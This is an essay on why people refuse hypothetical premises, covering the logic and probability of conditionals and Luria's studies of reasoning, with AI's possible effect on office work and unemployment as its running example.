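# Why people refuse hypothetical premises, and what the refusal costs in debate about AI and work

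## Hypothetical premises and the ways people refuse them

A hypothetical premise is a claim that one person asks another to reason from, whether or not either believes it. An emergency planner might ask, "Suppose the bridge closes. How will people get to work?" Law teachers, philosophers and economists also ask questions in this form. Quite often the other person refuses the premise and replies that the bridge is not going to close, or wants to know why anyone is asking.

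One person might ask what would happen to wages if AI could do most office work by 2030, and another might reply that it never will. The reply may be true, and a confident forecast can make the question less pressing. But the question was about how AI that capable would affect wages, and the first person still doesn't know whether they would fall, for whom, or what a government could do about it.

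### Supposing something without believing it

"We'll be home by ten if the train is on time" is a conditional. Its premise, which logicians call the antecedent, is that the train is on time, and its consequent is that we'll be home by ten. To suppose a premise is to take it as true for the sake of reasoning, without believing or asserting it. In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) describes a conditional belief as belief in the consequent "in the context of a supposition of the antecedent", and distinguishes it from a plain belief that something is the case.

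People reason this way constantly, often from premises they think unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone whose partner is about to go away. She doubts that she will need to get in touch, but thinks that if she does, she will need a phone number. Her doubt does not lead her to conclude that she would manage by telepathy. The same entry describes a person who thinks the Republicans won't win an election and also rejects the claim that if they do win, they will double income tax. These opinions are consistent, and the person could change either one and keep the other. In the case of wages, "It never will" is likewise an opinion about the premise, and it is compatible with any opinion about the conditional.

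A counterfactual is a conditional whose premise the speaker takes to be false, such as "if it had rained, we would have stayed in." Philosophers often use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that someone can say "if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" as evidence that Jones did ingest it. The entry also notes that after "Bob never danced", it sounds wrong to say "if Bob danced, Leland danced" but fine to say "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced". English therefore lets people reject a premise and still reason from it. Someone convinced that AI will never do most office work can say "it won't, but if it did, wages would...".

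How much the reply "that won't happen" contributes depends on the kind of question. If the question is about the future, the premise may still turn out to be true. Nobody yet knows how much office work AI will do by 2030, so a forecast is informative, though it belongs to a different discussion. A question about the past can start from a premise everyone knows is false, such as "What if Martin Luther King had died when he was stabbed in 1958?" Replying that he survived tells the questioner something she already knew. A third kind of question uses an invented case that was never presented as real. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to imagine that music lovers had kidnapped them and connected them to an unconscious violinist, who would die unless they stayed connected for nine months. Pointing out that music lovers don't do this is no objection to anything Thomson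 wrote. Problems arise when people mistake one kind of question for another, for instance by treating an open question about the future as science fiction, or an invented case as a prediction.

### Five forms of refusal

The plainest way to refuse a hypothetical is to deny its premise, which law teachers call fighting the facts. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Hypotheticals* (2003), a guide for law students, gives "That wouldn't happen" as the standard example and advises against it because the professor will repeat the question or change it to get around the objection. It is fair, though, to ask whether the speaker is predicting the event or only asking what would follow from it, since people who pose hypotheticals often leave that unclear.

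Others change the premise until it has a comfortable answer. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some people answer that they would call the police. TimS (2012) objects in *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that they are no longer talking about the moral intuitions the case exists to explore. This change is easy to see, but replacing the premise with a more believable one is much harder to spot. For example, someone asked about AI doing most office work may give a sensible answer about AI helping office workers write faster. This is premise substitution, and the person doing it may not notice. Someone who sees the ambiguity can instead ask "do you mean does the work, or helps with it?", which leaves the choice to the questioner.

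A third response is to keep demanding more detail. Lieberman (2014), in *Fight the Hypo*, lists such questions about a variant in which the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a fat man off a footbridge. What if I'm not strong enough? What if he resists? What if he lands in the wrong place, isn't heavy enough, or takes me over with him? Lieberman, a law professor, thinks it is rational to wonder about these things, and his case for raising them belongs with the good reasons for refusal. But nobody posing a hypothetical could satisfy the demand in full. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen, that the match was dry, that the wind was light, and apparently endless other conditions. Every hypothetical is incomplete in this way, including those people answer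 willingly, so incompleteness alone can't be the objection.

A request for detail is fair when the answer depends on that detail and the person asking can say how. Someone who says, "If the AI costs a tenth of a clerk's pay I'd expect one thing, and if it costs more than the clerk I'd expect another. Which is it?" has already partly answered the question. It is also fair to ask whether "what should happen to wages" calls for a forecast or a policy, since "should" allows both.

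Some people respond to a hypothetical by attacking the person who poses it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Using Hypotheticals When Debating Law in the Blogosphere* (2010), a post on an American law blog, describes how this happens. A commenter who cares about horses, pets and farm animals proposes making it a crime to kill any living thing. A second commenter asks whether a person who takes medicine to kill the bacteria in a staph infection would be guilty. The second commenter is pointing out that "any living thing" covers too much, and chose bacteria because they are as unlike horses as possible. The first commenter hears a comparison, and replies that the second sees animals as no better than germs. The post attributes the misunderstanding largely to training. Lawyers expect the facts of a hypothetical to be remote from the case at hand, while many other people take the hypothetical as a claim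 that the two are alike. Asking "What are you trying to test?" would have cleared up the misunderstanding without hostility.

Finally, a person can decline to answer, like an official who is asked about AI and wages and says that she doesn't deal in hypotheticals. This is easy to confuse with "I don't know", which is often the best answer available. But someone who says "I don't know" after supposing the premise and trying to work out what would follow has done what the question required.

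These forms overlap in conversation, and a single sentence is often not enough to classify a reply. The rest of the exchange usually makes the classification clear. For example, a person who wanted clarification answers the question once they have it.

### What hypotheticals are for

One purpose of a hypothetical is to isolate a principle that is hard to see among the other considerations in real cases. Thomson's violinist does this for the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus has a right to life. The violinist has a right to life too, yet most readers don't feel obliged to stay connected to him for nine months to keep him alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) credits the case with separating two ideas people had confused, a right to life and a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. An opponent can still engage with the argument by changing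 the story to get a different result, but one who dismisses it as a useless fiction gives up the chance to say where the comparison fails.

TimS takes a similar case from criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a person knowingly causes a result only if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside and throws salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that the salt will protect everyone in the building. Charlie dies. By the Code's definition, Bob did not knowingly kill him, because Bob wasn't aware that Charlie was practically certain to die. People usually object that no jury would believe Bob. TimS agrees, and expects that a real Bob would go to prison. But the objection is about how prosecutors prove a state of mind, not how the Code defines it, so a student can be right about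 the jury without knowing what "knowing" means in the Code.

TimS goes too far when he claims that challenging the premises is exactly the same as saying that the topic doesn't interest you, since the commenter who wanted to protect animals was, if anything, too interested. Readers of the post also complained that many hypotheticals are traps, built so that anyone who accepts the set-up has already lost the argument. TimS conceded that dodging a loaded question can be right, and added a note restating his thesis as "Notice and Justify changing the subject", which is much easier to defend than a ban. Another reader would tell reluctant people that they evidently didn't trust his motives, and offer to come back to the subject once he had earned their trust. When asked how well this worked, he answered "Poorly", though it had worked better than anything else he had tried, except not putting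 hypotheticals to people who distrusted him.

A more promising suggestion in the same thread was to state the point of the question in the question. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car rather than a goat, and then gets the chance to switch. Someone asked "would you switch?" may reply that they like goats. Asking which choice gives the better chance of winning the car rules out that reply. The commenter admitted that the method works less well for moral cases, where the questioner often wants to learn what the other person thinks is relevant.

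The second purpose of hypotheticals is to test consistency, which courts do in public. *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, by Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, describes the steps in arguments before the US Supreme Court. An advocate proposes a rule that would decide the case in the client's favour. A justice describes a different situation in which the rule seems to give the wrong result. The advocate can then defend the rule and accept its result, amend the rule, or replace it.

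Their main example is *California v. Carney*, a 1985 case about whether police needed a warrant to search a motor home in a San Diego parking lot. The state's advocate proposed that police need no warrant to search anything that has wheels and moves under its own power. A justice asked about a motor home that had stood for three months in a mobile home park, connected to water and electricity. The advocate kept to his rule, arguing that police can't tell how long a vehicle has been there. Carney's advocate proposed the opposite rule, that police need a warrant to search any place with the signs of a home. When asked about a big Cadillac with curtains and a bed, he narrowed the rule to features that an officer could observe. After a hypothetical about a van moving down the road, he added an exception for vehicles about to move.

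Either man could have answered that the motor home was in a parking lot, not a mobile home park, and that nobody had mentioned a Cadillac. Those answers would have been true but would not have helped the court, which had to choose a rule that would also apply to vehicles in later cases.

Law teachers use the same method on students. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something of value. The professor asks whether $100 is enough, then $10, one cent, a peppercorn, half a peppercorn, and a speck of dust. Legal Theory Lexicon advises students who notice the slippery slope to say that the case is entering a grey area, or to follow the series to its end and admit where it has led them. Both replies accept the hypothetical while resisting the professor's conclusion.

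The third purpose is to prepare a plan. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) defines a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal, stress-free setting. Officials hear that something has gone wrong and work out what they would do under their current plans. The UK government's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* describe a tougher variant, the stress test, as a discussion that challenges the players' planning assumptions.

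The people who run these exercises seem to expect refusal. CISA's *Exercise Briefing* (2020), a template for opening the session, asks players to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented, which addresses denial. It promises that there are no hidden agendas or trick questions, which addresses suspicion of the organisers. It also states that decisions set no precedent and may not reflect an organisation's final position, so that an official can answer without committing her employer to anything. None of this requires the players to think the attack will happen. We would need evidence to know whether such assurances work.

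### Why someone might refuse

People may say "It never will" for different reasons. Some may be unable to reason from a claim they disbelieve. If so, they should have trouble with dull premises as well as alarming ones, and practice or schooling should help. A slip in reasoning would look different, because the person would accept the premise at first and then let their ordinary beliefs creep back in before reaching an answer. If the objection is moral, the difficulty should depend on the subject. The same person would reason easily about late trains but refuse a premise that touches something they hold sacred or seems to help a political opponent. The refusal may also be good judgement, because the question is loaded or too far from anything real to be worth the trouble. In that case, the person should stop refusing when someone asks a better question.

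## How a conditional claim is judged: possible worlds, causal models and probability

Someone who accepts a premise still has to work out what follows from it. The usual description of how to do this comes from a footnote that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929, and much of the later work on "if" extends or disputes it. Most theories of conditionals separate whether a premise is true from what would follow if it were. The main exception is the theory in logic textbooks, under which any conditional with a false premise is true.

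### The Ramsey test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* quotes Ramsey's example of a man who decides not to eat a cake because he thinks it would make him ill. We think he is wrong. He leaves the cake alone and stays well. Ramsey asked what we and the man disagree about, since we agree on every fact. He answered that before the event, we and the man had different degrees of belief in his falling ill, given that he ate the cake.

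In Ramsey's footnote, two people are arguing about "If p, will q?" and both are in doubt about p. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue on that basis about q, which philosophers now call the Ramsey test. Ramsey described the test for people who are unsure of p. He thought that for someone certain that p is false, the question meant nothing except as a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

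The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, extended the test to premises that a person already disbelieves. His version has three steps:

1. Add the premise, hypothetically, to your beliefs.
2. Change whatever else you must to keep your beliefs consistent, without changing the premise.
3. See whether the consequent is then true.

A woman might believe that AI won't be able to do most office work by 2030, and that firms will employ as many clerks then as they do now. If she supposes that AI will be able to do the work, she has to set aside the first belief and probably the second. She can keep her views on how quickly people who lose their jobs find new ones and how governments respond to recessions.

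The second step requires you to keep the premise and adjust your other beliefs to fit it. This differs from hearing something very surprising from a colleague, when you may reasonably decide that he is mistaken and keep your existing beliefs. Someone who alters the premise until it fits the rest of her beliefs has made a premise substitution. The step doesn't specify which other beliefs to give up, and there is usually more than one way to restore consistency.

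### Oswald and Kennedy

Two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy look almost the same:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Most people accept the first and reject the second. The first is an indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case, and the second is a counterfactual. In *Structural counterfactuals*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) explains the difference by what we hold fixed. For the indicative, we keep our knowledge that somebody killed Kennedy and add that it wasn't Oswald, so it must have been someone else. For the counterfactual, we go back to before the shooting, suppose that for some unknown reason Oswald doesn't fire, and work out what would follow, which need not include Kennedy's death.

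The grammar is only a rough guide to which question a speaker has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a point of Edgington's with an example in which the FBI has narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones, and arrests Oswald. Asked why she brought Jones in, the director says, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." Her sentence has the form of a counterfactual, but she is reporting where the evidence pointed and doesn't mean that Jones was ready to commit the murder if Oswald didn't.

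An indicative about the future can also turn into a counterfactual as time passes. Before a coin toss I tell you, "If it lands heads, you'll win." It lands tails, and I say, "If it had landed heads, you would have won." Both sentences express the same opinion about the bet. Similarly, "If AI can do most office work by 2030, unemployment will pass 10%" is an indicative now. If 2030 passes without such AI, someone who still holds that opinion will say, "If AI had been able to do most office work by 2030, unemployment would have passed 10%."

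### Closest worlds

The Ramsey test describes when to believe a conditional. Stalnaker also used possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, to explain when one is true. On his account, "if A, then C" is true when C holds in a world where A is true and that otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. David Lewis developed a similar account of counterfactuals in 1973. He allowed several worlds to be equally close to the actual one, so C must hold in all the closest worlds where A is true.

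Suppose, for example, that a fire starts if and only if someone strikes the match and the room contains oxygen. The room does contain oxygen, but nobody strikes the match, so there is no fire. The conditional "If someone had struck the match, there would have been a fire" is true, because in all the closest worlds where someone strikes it, the room still contains oxygen and a fire starts.

If the premise is instead that someone strikes the match in a room without oxygen, the closest worlds are different and the match doesn't light. Adding detail to a premise can therefore reverse the answer, and more detail can reverse it again. Lewis illustrated this with sequences like this one: if I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I wouldn't have; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing against snails, I would have. All three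 can be true together. So one person can say that unemployment would rise if AI did most office work, and another that it would stay low if AI did most office work and the government paid firms to keep their staff, without contradicting each other.

It is hard to say what makes one world closer than another. The actual world has no fire, and neither does a world where someone strikes the match just as the oxygen disappears. In that respect, such a world resembles ours more than a world with a fire does. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem in 1975 with the example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does.

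Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a possible world close to ours. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, and then by avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an extra small violation and achieves only approximate resemblance afterwards, so the world with the war is closer.

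Even this ranking has counterexamples. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems plainly true, but only if we hold fixed how the coin landed, and that kind of particular fact is unimportant in Lewis's ranking. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such cases.

### Causal models

Pearl's alternative replaces closeness with a model of how things work. The model contains background conditions, which it leaves unexplained, and equations that give the value of every other variable. To judge a counterfactual, the reasoner goes through three steps:

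1. Infer the background conditions from what is known (Pearl calls this abduction).
2. Set the premise, by replacing the equation for that variable with the value the premise gives it, and leave the other equations alone (action).
3. Compute the result from the altered model (prediction).

In the match example, the first step establishes that there is oxygen in the room. The second has someone strike the match, without changing whatever put the oxygen there. The third combines the two and gives a fire, as before. The oxygen stays, because striking the match doesn't require removing it. Pearl treats the Nixon example the same way. Nixon can press the button without the switch being disconnected, so the minimal change leaves the switch connected. The coin still lands heads, because the conditions that made it do so are part of the background and the bet doesn't affect them.

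The first step matters more when the background is uncertain. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, varies the match example so that one fair coin determines whether the room contains oxygen and a second determines whether someone strikes the match. We know only that there was no fire. The coins give four equally likely combinations, and the absence of fire rules out the one with both oxygen and a struck match. One of the remaining three has oxygen, so the probability that there would have been a fire if someone had struck the match is 1/3, not the 1/2 we would get by skipping the first step.

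A possible-worlds theorist can also reach 1/3 by taking each of the three remaining worlds, moving to the closest world where someone strikes the match, and counting how many of those contain a fire. Pearl notes that his procedure can be read as shifting weight between worlds in roughly this way, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar. The two accounts therefore often agree, but Pearl's has the advantage that its equations show which facts to hold fixed, so it doesn't need Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity.

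Now suppose one flip of a fair coin determines whether there is both oxygen and a struck match, or neither. If you learn that someone struck the match, you can be certain there was a fire, because the match is struck only when there is oxygen. If you strike the match yourself, regardless of how the coin landed, you get a fire half the time. And if you know there was no fire, you can infer that there was no oxygen, so striking the match would not have started one. The premise is a struck match in all three cases, but the probability of fire is 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively.

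The same ambiguity affects claims about AI and jobs. News that AI can do most office work would also be evidence of other things, such as years of heavy investment, which might itself have created jobs. A forecaster should use that evidence, but a government deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down needs to know what the AI itself would change.

Pearl's method requires both the equations and the probabilities of the background conditions, and experiments can't always supply them. Pearl's example is the share of patients who recovered with a treatment and would not have recovered without it. No trial can measure that share directly, because nobody can observe the same patient's illness both with and without the treatment. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also says that the method's prerequisites may limit its use, and describes a statistical technique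 for estimating counterfactual outcomes without a full causal model. Nobody has a complete set of equations for an economy, so any answer about AI and wages rests partly on judgement about what to put in the model.

### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that even a tiny chance of a different outcome makes a counterfactual false, and that most ordinary counterfactuals are therefore false. For example, according to quantum mechanics, there is a minuscule chance that all the air in your office will end up outside it, so he argues it is false that if you were in your office, you would breathe normally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, many philosophers have tried to resist the argument, for instance by saying that such remote possibilities don't count in ordinary conversation. An easier approach in policy debates is to ask how likely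 the consequent is, supposing the premise is true. A single scenario in which unemployment stays low is enough to refute the claim that it would certainly rise, but does little against the claim that it would probably rise.

The tool for this is conditional probability. Suppose that 70% of the balls in a bag are red, and 60% of the red balls have a black spot. The probability of drawing a red ball with a black spot is 60% of 70%, or 42%. Dividing 42% by 70% gets back to 60%, the probability of a black spot on the supposition that the ball is red. In general:

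P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Let A be "AI can do most office work by 2030" and C be "unemployment passes 10%". Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.2, and gives C a probability of 0.7 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. These numbers are invented for illustration. They can be pictured as shares of 100 equally likely futures.

| | Unemployment passes 10% | It does not | Total |
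|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work by 2030 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| AI cannot | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Four different probabilities come out of this table:

- P(A and C), the probability that capable AI arrives and unemployment passes 10%, is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.
- P(C), the unconditional forecast, is 0.14 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22.
- P(C|A), the conditional forecast, is 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.70.
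- P(not A or C) is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, because only six futures have capable AI without high unemployment.

The 0.94 comes from reading the claim as what logicians call a material conditional. Textbook logic treats "if A, then C" as equivalent to "not A or C", which is false only when A is true and C is false. There is a respectable argument for this. If all you know about two balls is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. The definition also works well in mathematics, where people seldom have to reason from premises that are merely unlikely.

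The material conditional works badly for uncertain premises. Of the 94 futures in which it is true, 80 have no capable AI, so they contain no information about what capable AI would do to employment. The rival claim, "if A, then unemployment does not pass 10%", is false in only 14 futures, so its probability is 0.86. Someone who used the material conditional would therefore have to call both claims very likely. Conditional probability gives them 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, as they should if the people who assert them are disagreeing.

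An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows an even wider gap. A person is 90% certain that Sue won't be offered a job, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would decline an offer. The material conditional "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline it" is then 91% likely, but that figure shouldn't influence anyone deciding whether to make her an offer.

### Why an unlikely premise leaves the conditional alone

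Suppose the forecaster becomes much more sceptical about AI and cuts P(A) from 0.2 to 0.02, but doesn't change her view of what would happen if capable AI arrived. P(A and C) falls to 0.014. Dividing that by 0.02 still gives a conditional forecast of 0.70, because she has made the top row of the table smaller without changing the proportions inside it. But the probability of the material conditional rises to 0.994. By that measure, as capable AI becomes less likely, we should become more certain that it would cause mass unemployment, and almost as certain that it wouldn't.

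The logician Ernest Adams devised a test that shows what is wrong with arguing from "it won't happen". The improbability of a claim is one minus its probability. Adams counted an argument as valid if the improbability of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. The argument "AI won't be able to do most office work by 2030, so if it can, unemployment won't pass 10%" fails this test because, in the table, its premise has an improbability of 0.2 and its conclusion has one of 0.7.

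One qualification is that a person's reason for doubting the premise may also bear on the conditional. Someone might doubt that AI will manage most office work because he thinks the last few tasks in each job are unusually hard to automate, and for the same reason expect firms to keep people on even after AI can do most of the work. He should then lower P(C|A) too, but his reason is a belief about office jobs, and he ought to state it. The other qualification is that the formula gives no answer for people who put P(A) at exactly zero, because it requires dividing by zero. They can still ask the counterfactual question, for which Adams suggested using the probabilities one had before learning that the premise was false.

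Doubt about the premise does change the unconditional forecast. If P(A) is 0.02 instead of 0.2, P(C) falls from 0.22 to about 0.11, so "it won't happen" is a relevant reply to someone who has predicted high unemployment. But even P(A) and P(C|A) together don't determine P(C). If we know only that P(A) is 0.2 and P(C|A) is 0.7, P(C) could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94, depending on how many of the 80 futures without capable AI have high unemployment.

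An unconditional forecast can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a second forecaster puts P(A) at 0.6 and P(C|A) at 0.3, and agrees with the first that P(C|not A) is 0.1. His forecast is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, the same as hers. She thinks capable AI is unlikely but would probably bring high unemployment, while he thinks it is likely but probably wouldn't. If each reports only the 22%, neither will find out that they disagree about both the technology and the labour market.

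Lewis proved in 1976 that no proposition has a probability that equals P(C|A) in every case, which partly explains why philosophers still argue about "if". A conditional probability such as 0.70 therefore can't always be read as the probability that a sentence, "if A, then C", is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Suppose there were such a proposition. If it follows from "not A or C", it is true whenever A is false, so it can't be improbable when A is probably false. But the claim that Sue would decline the job is improbable even though A is probably false. If the proposition doesn't follow from "not A or C", someone who thinks A possible could be certain of that without being certain of the proposition, even though her P(C|A) would be 1.

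Some philosophers conclude that conditionals aren't true or false, and that asserting one means judging the consequent while supposing the antecedent. Bacon (2015), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, avoids this conclusion by letting the proposition that "if A, then C" expresses vary with the evidence under discussion, and shows that this version of Stalnaker's thesis is consistent. The arithmetic in the table is the same on either view.

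### Premises that don't fix which world is meant

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a pair of sentences that cause trouble for every account so far:

- If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb.
- If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used catapults.

"If Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb" sounds right in a conversation about his brutality, while "he would have used catapults" sounds right in one about his choice of weapons. The premise puts Caesar in Korea but leaves open whether he brings his ancient arsenal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Quine used such pairs to cast doubt on whether counterfactuals can be analyzed systematically. Most theorists since have been more hopeful, and hold that listeners can tell from the context which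 facts to carry over.

That works when the speakers share a context, which people arguing about AI often don't. One economist who hears "suppose AI can do most office work by 2030" may assume that today's labour laws and welfare system stay in place, while another assumes that governments will have changed them by then. They could give very different probabilities for high unemployment without disagreeing about economics. A listener who notices that a premise leaves out such details may reasonably want them specified before answering.

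A conditional can also be ambiguous about how its premise came to be true. Imagine a thrill-seeking friend sitting on the edge of a roof. If she had jumped, she would have fallen to her death. But she isn't suicidal, so it also seems right that if she had jumped, she would first have put up a net. The second reading backtracks, meaning it revises the past to explain how the premise came about. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that Pearl's standard procedure instead keeps the background conditions the same and changes the causal laws to fit the premise. On the non-backtracking reading, a premise about AI describes something like its sudden arrival in an otherwise unchanged economy. On the backtracking reading, AI will have improved for years beforehand, and some office workers will have seen it coming and changed jobs.

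Premises that contain "or" cause a further problem. Suppose Spain preferred to stay out of the Second World War but favoured the Axis over the Allies. Then it seems true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have chosen the Axis, but we can't infer from this what would have followed had Spain fought for the Allies. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, notes that causal models as he first formulated them exclude such premises, while the closest-world account gives each one a truth value.

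Most interesting premises about AI have a hidden "or" of this kind. AI that can do most office work might be cheap or expensive, and might arrive next year or in the last week of 2030. Under the closest-world account, people judge the claim by the version that departs least from the present, which is likely to be late and mild. Under conditional probability, they consider all the versions and weight each by its likelihood. Someone using the first method could sincerely expect little disruption while someone using the second expects a lot, so it helps to ask whether an answer is about the mildest case or the average one.

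### Premises that may be impossible

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. If he had succeeded, he would be a famous mathematician. It doesn't seem true that if he had succeeded, he would have eliminated world hunger. But on the standard accounts both conditionals are trivially true, because there are no possible worlds in which Hobbes squares the circle, and so none in which he does it and people stay hungry.

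Some philosophers accept this result and look for another explanation of why the second sentence sounds false. Others add impossible worlds to the theory, and then have to explain what makes one impossible world closer than another. People who call very capable AI impossible often don't raise this problem, because they mean that engineers won't manage to build it, or won't do so soon. That is a claim about the actual world, and it leaves many possible worlds in which the engineers succeed.

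### Is supposing reliable?

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks philosophers have trusted the Ramsey test too much. Berto (2022) sets out his argument in *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics*. Williamson agrees that we mainly assess conditionals by supposing the premise, developing its consequences and then judging the consequent. But he regards this as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that works nearly all the time and fails in unusual cases. Applied strictly to degrees of belief, it leads to contradictions like the one Lewis found. The meaning of a word has to be consistent even if our useful habits are not, so Williamson returns to the textbook view that "if A, then C" means "not A or C", and attributes the apparent counterexamples to the heuristic. He says something similar about Hobbes and world hunger.

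If Williamson is right, the sentence "if AI can do most office work by 2030, unemployment will pass 10%" is 94% likely to be true in the example above, and it seems only 70% likely because of how we think. This would be a surprising discovery about English, but it would make little difference to a finance minister, who wants to know in how many of the 20 futures with capable AI unemployment passes 10%. She can ask that without using the word "if", and the answer is 14.

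Berto argues that Williamson has misdescribed how people judge conditionals, but takes no side on what "if" means. You might think that Finland is very unlikely to win the football World Cup, whoever it plays next. If you then suppose that the next opponent is Uruguay and think it over, you still expect Finland not to win. By Williamson's procedure, you should accept "If Uruguay is the next opponent, Finland won't win the tournament." Berto thinks you wouldn't, because the sentence suggests that playing Uruguay makes a difference. You would instead say that Finland won't win whether or not it plays Uruguay.

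He also cites experiments by Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge, who gave two groups of people the same 30 short stories. One group rated how acceptable a conditional was, and the other judged how probable its consequent was, supposing its premise was true. In many cases, the acceptability ratings were significantly lower than the probabilities. The two measures were closely related only where the consequent followed deductively from the premise and background assumptions. This is evidence about how people ordinarily judge "if" statements. In *Reasoning about possibilities*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) rightly distinguish such judgements from the logic of possible worlds.

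Berto suggests that people accept "if A, then C" only if they accept C on the supposition of A and also think that A makes a relevant difference to C. He leaves open how to define a relevant difference. For someone reporting a forecast, the simplest precaution is to give P(C|not A) alongside P(C|A). If the forecaster in the example said only that unemployment has a 70% chance of passing 10% given capable AI, a listener couldn't tell whether AI had anything to do with it. Her 10% estimate for the same outcome without capable AI shows that she thinks the two are closely connected. If that estimate were also 70%, she should say that high unemployment is likely whether or not AI learns to do office work.

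## Is refusal a lack of ability? Evidence from schooling, culture and belief

Some of the earliest evidence that refusal might be a lack of ability comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. In the early 1930s he gave villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan) premises about cotton and bears and asked what followed from them. Many villagers who had never been to school refused even these everyday premises, while neighbours with a little education reasoned from them readily. Psychologists still disagree about whether those who refused were unable to do what he asked or saw no reason to.

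### White bears

Luria chose the region because the state was rapidly collectivising farms and opening schools there, which let him compare illiterate peasants with neighbours who had taken a short course or helped to run a collective farm. He recalls in *Cultural Differences in Thinking* that his team worked in tea houses and around campfires, and talked with people at length before introducing the problems as something like the riddles villagers already knew.

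Some of the problems were syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. In one, which used things the villagers knew about, the interviewer said that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow in England. In another, which went beyond their experience, the interviewer said that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour its bears are.

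A 37-year-old villager answered that there are different sorts of bears. When the interviewer repeated the problem, he said he had seen a black bear and never any others. When the interviewer pressed him on what the words implied, he said that only someone who had been there could answer, though he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told people about it. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, from the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. When asked which of them was right, the first man replied, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

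Counihan's *Looking for logic in all the wrong places* (2008) reproduces Luria's figures for 15 illiterate peasants and 15 young farm activists with a little education. Nine of the peasants answered the familiar problems correctly at once, and the other six did when told to rely on the interviewer's words. On the unfamiliar problems, two peasants answered correctly at once, and four more did after the same prompt. All 15 activists solved both kinds immediately.

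Luria thought the villagers reasoned very well about matters that concerned them. But he believed that when premises were unfamiliar, they distrusted anything they hadn't seen for themselves and took "all bears" as a remark about some particular bears, so they treated the problem as three unrelated sentences. He concluded that they had not learned to use syllogisms to draw inferences. His best evidence is what people remembered. The interviewer told them that precious metals don't rust and that gold is a precious metal, asked whether gold rusts, and had them repeat the whole problem. One person repeated only two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold does, which left no premises to reason from.

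The replies about bears are less convincing as evidence that people couldn't reason logically. The man who wouldn't name a colour had a sensible rule about which travellers to believe. He also reasoned conditionally about cotton, saying that it won't grow in England if it's cold there, but will grow if the soil is loose and good. Khamrak, a forty-year-old miller, thought for a long time and said that, judging from the place, the bears should be white. Then he protested that "we have never been there". He had found the answer but didn't want to vouch for it. Counihan argues that such people engaged with the premises normally, then refused for good reason to give a definite answer.

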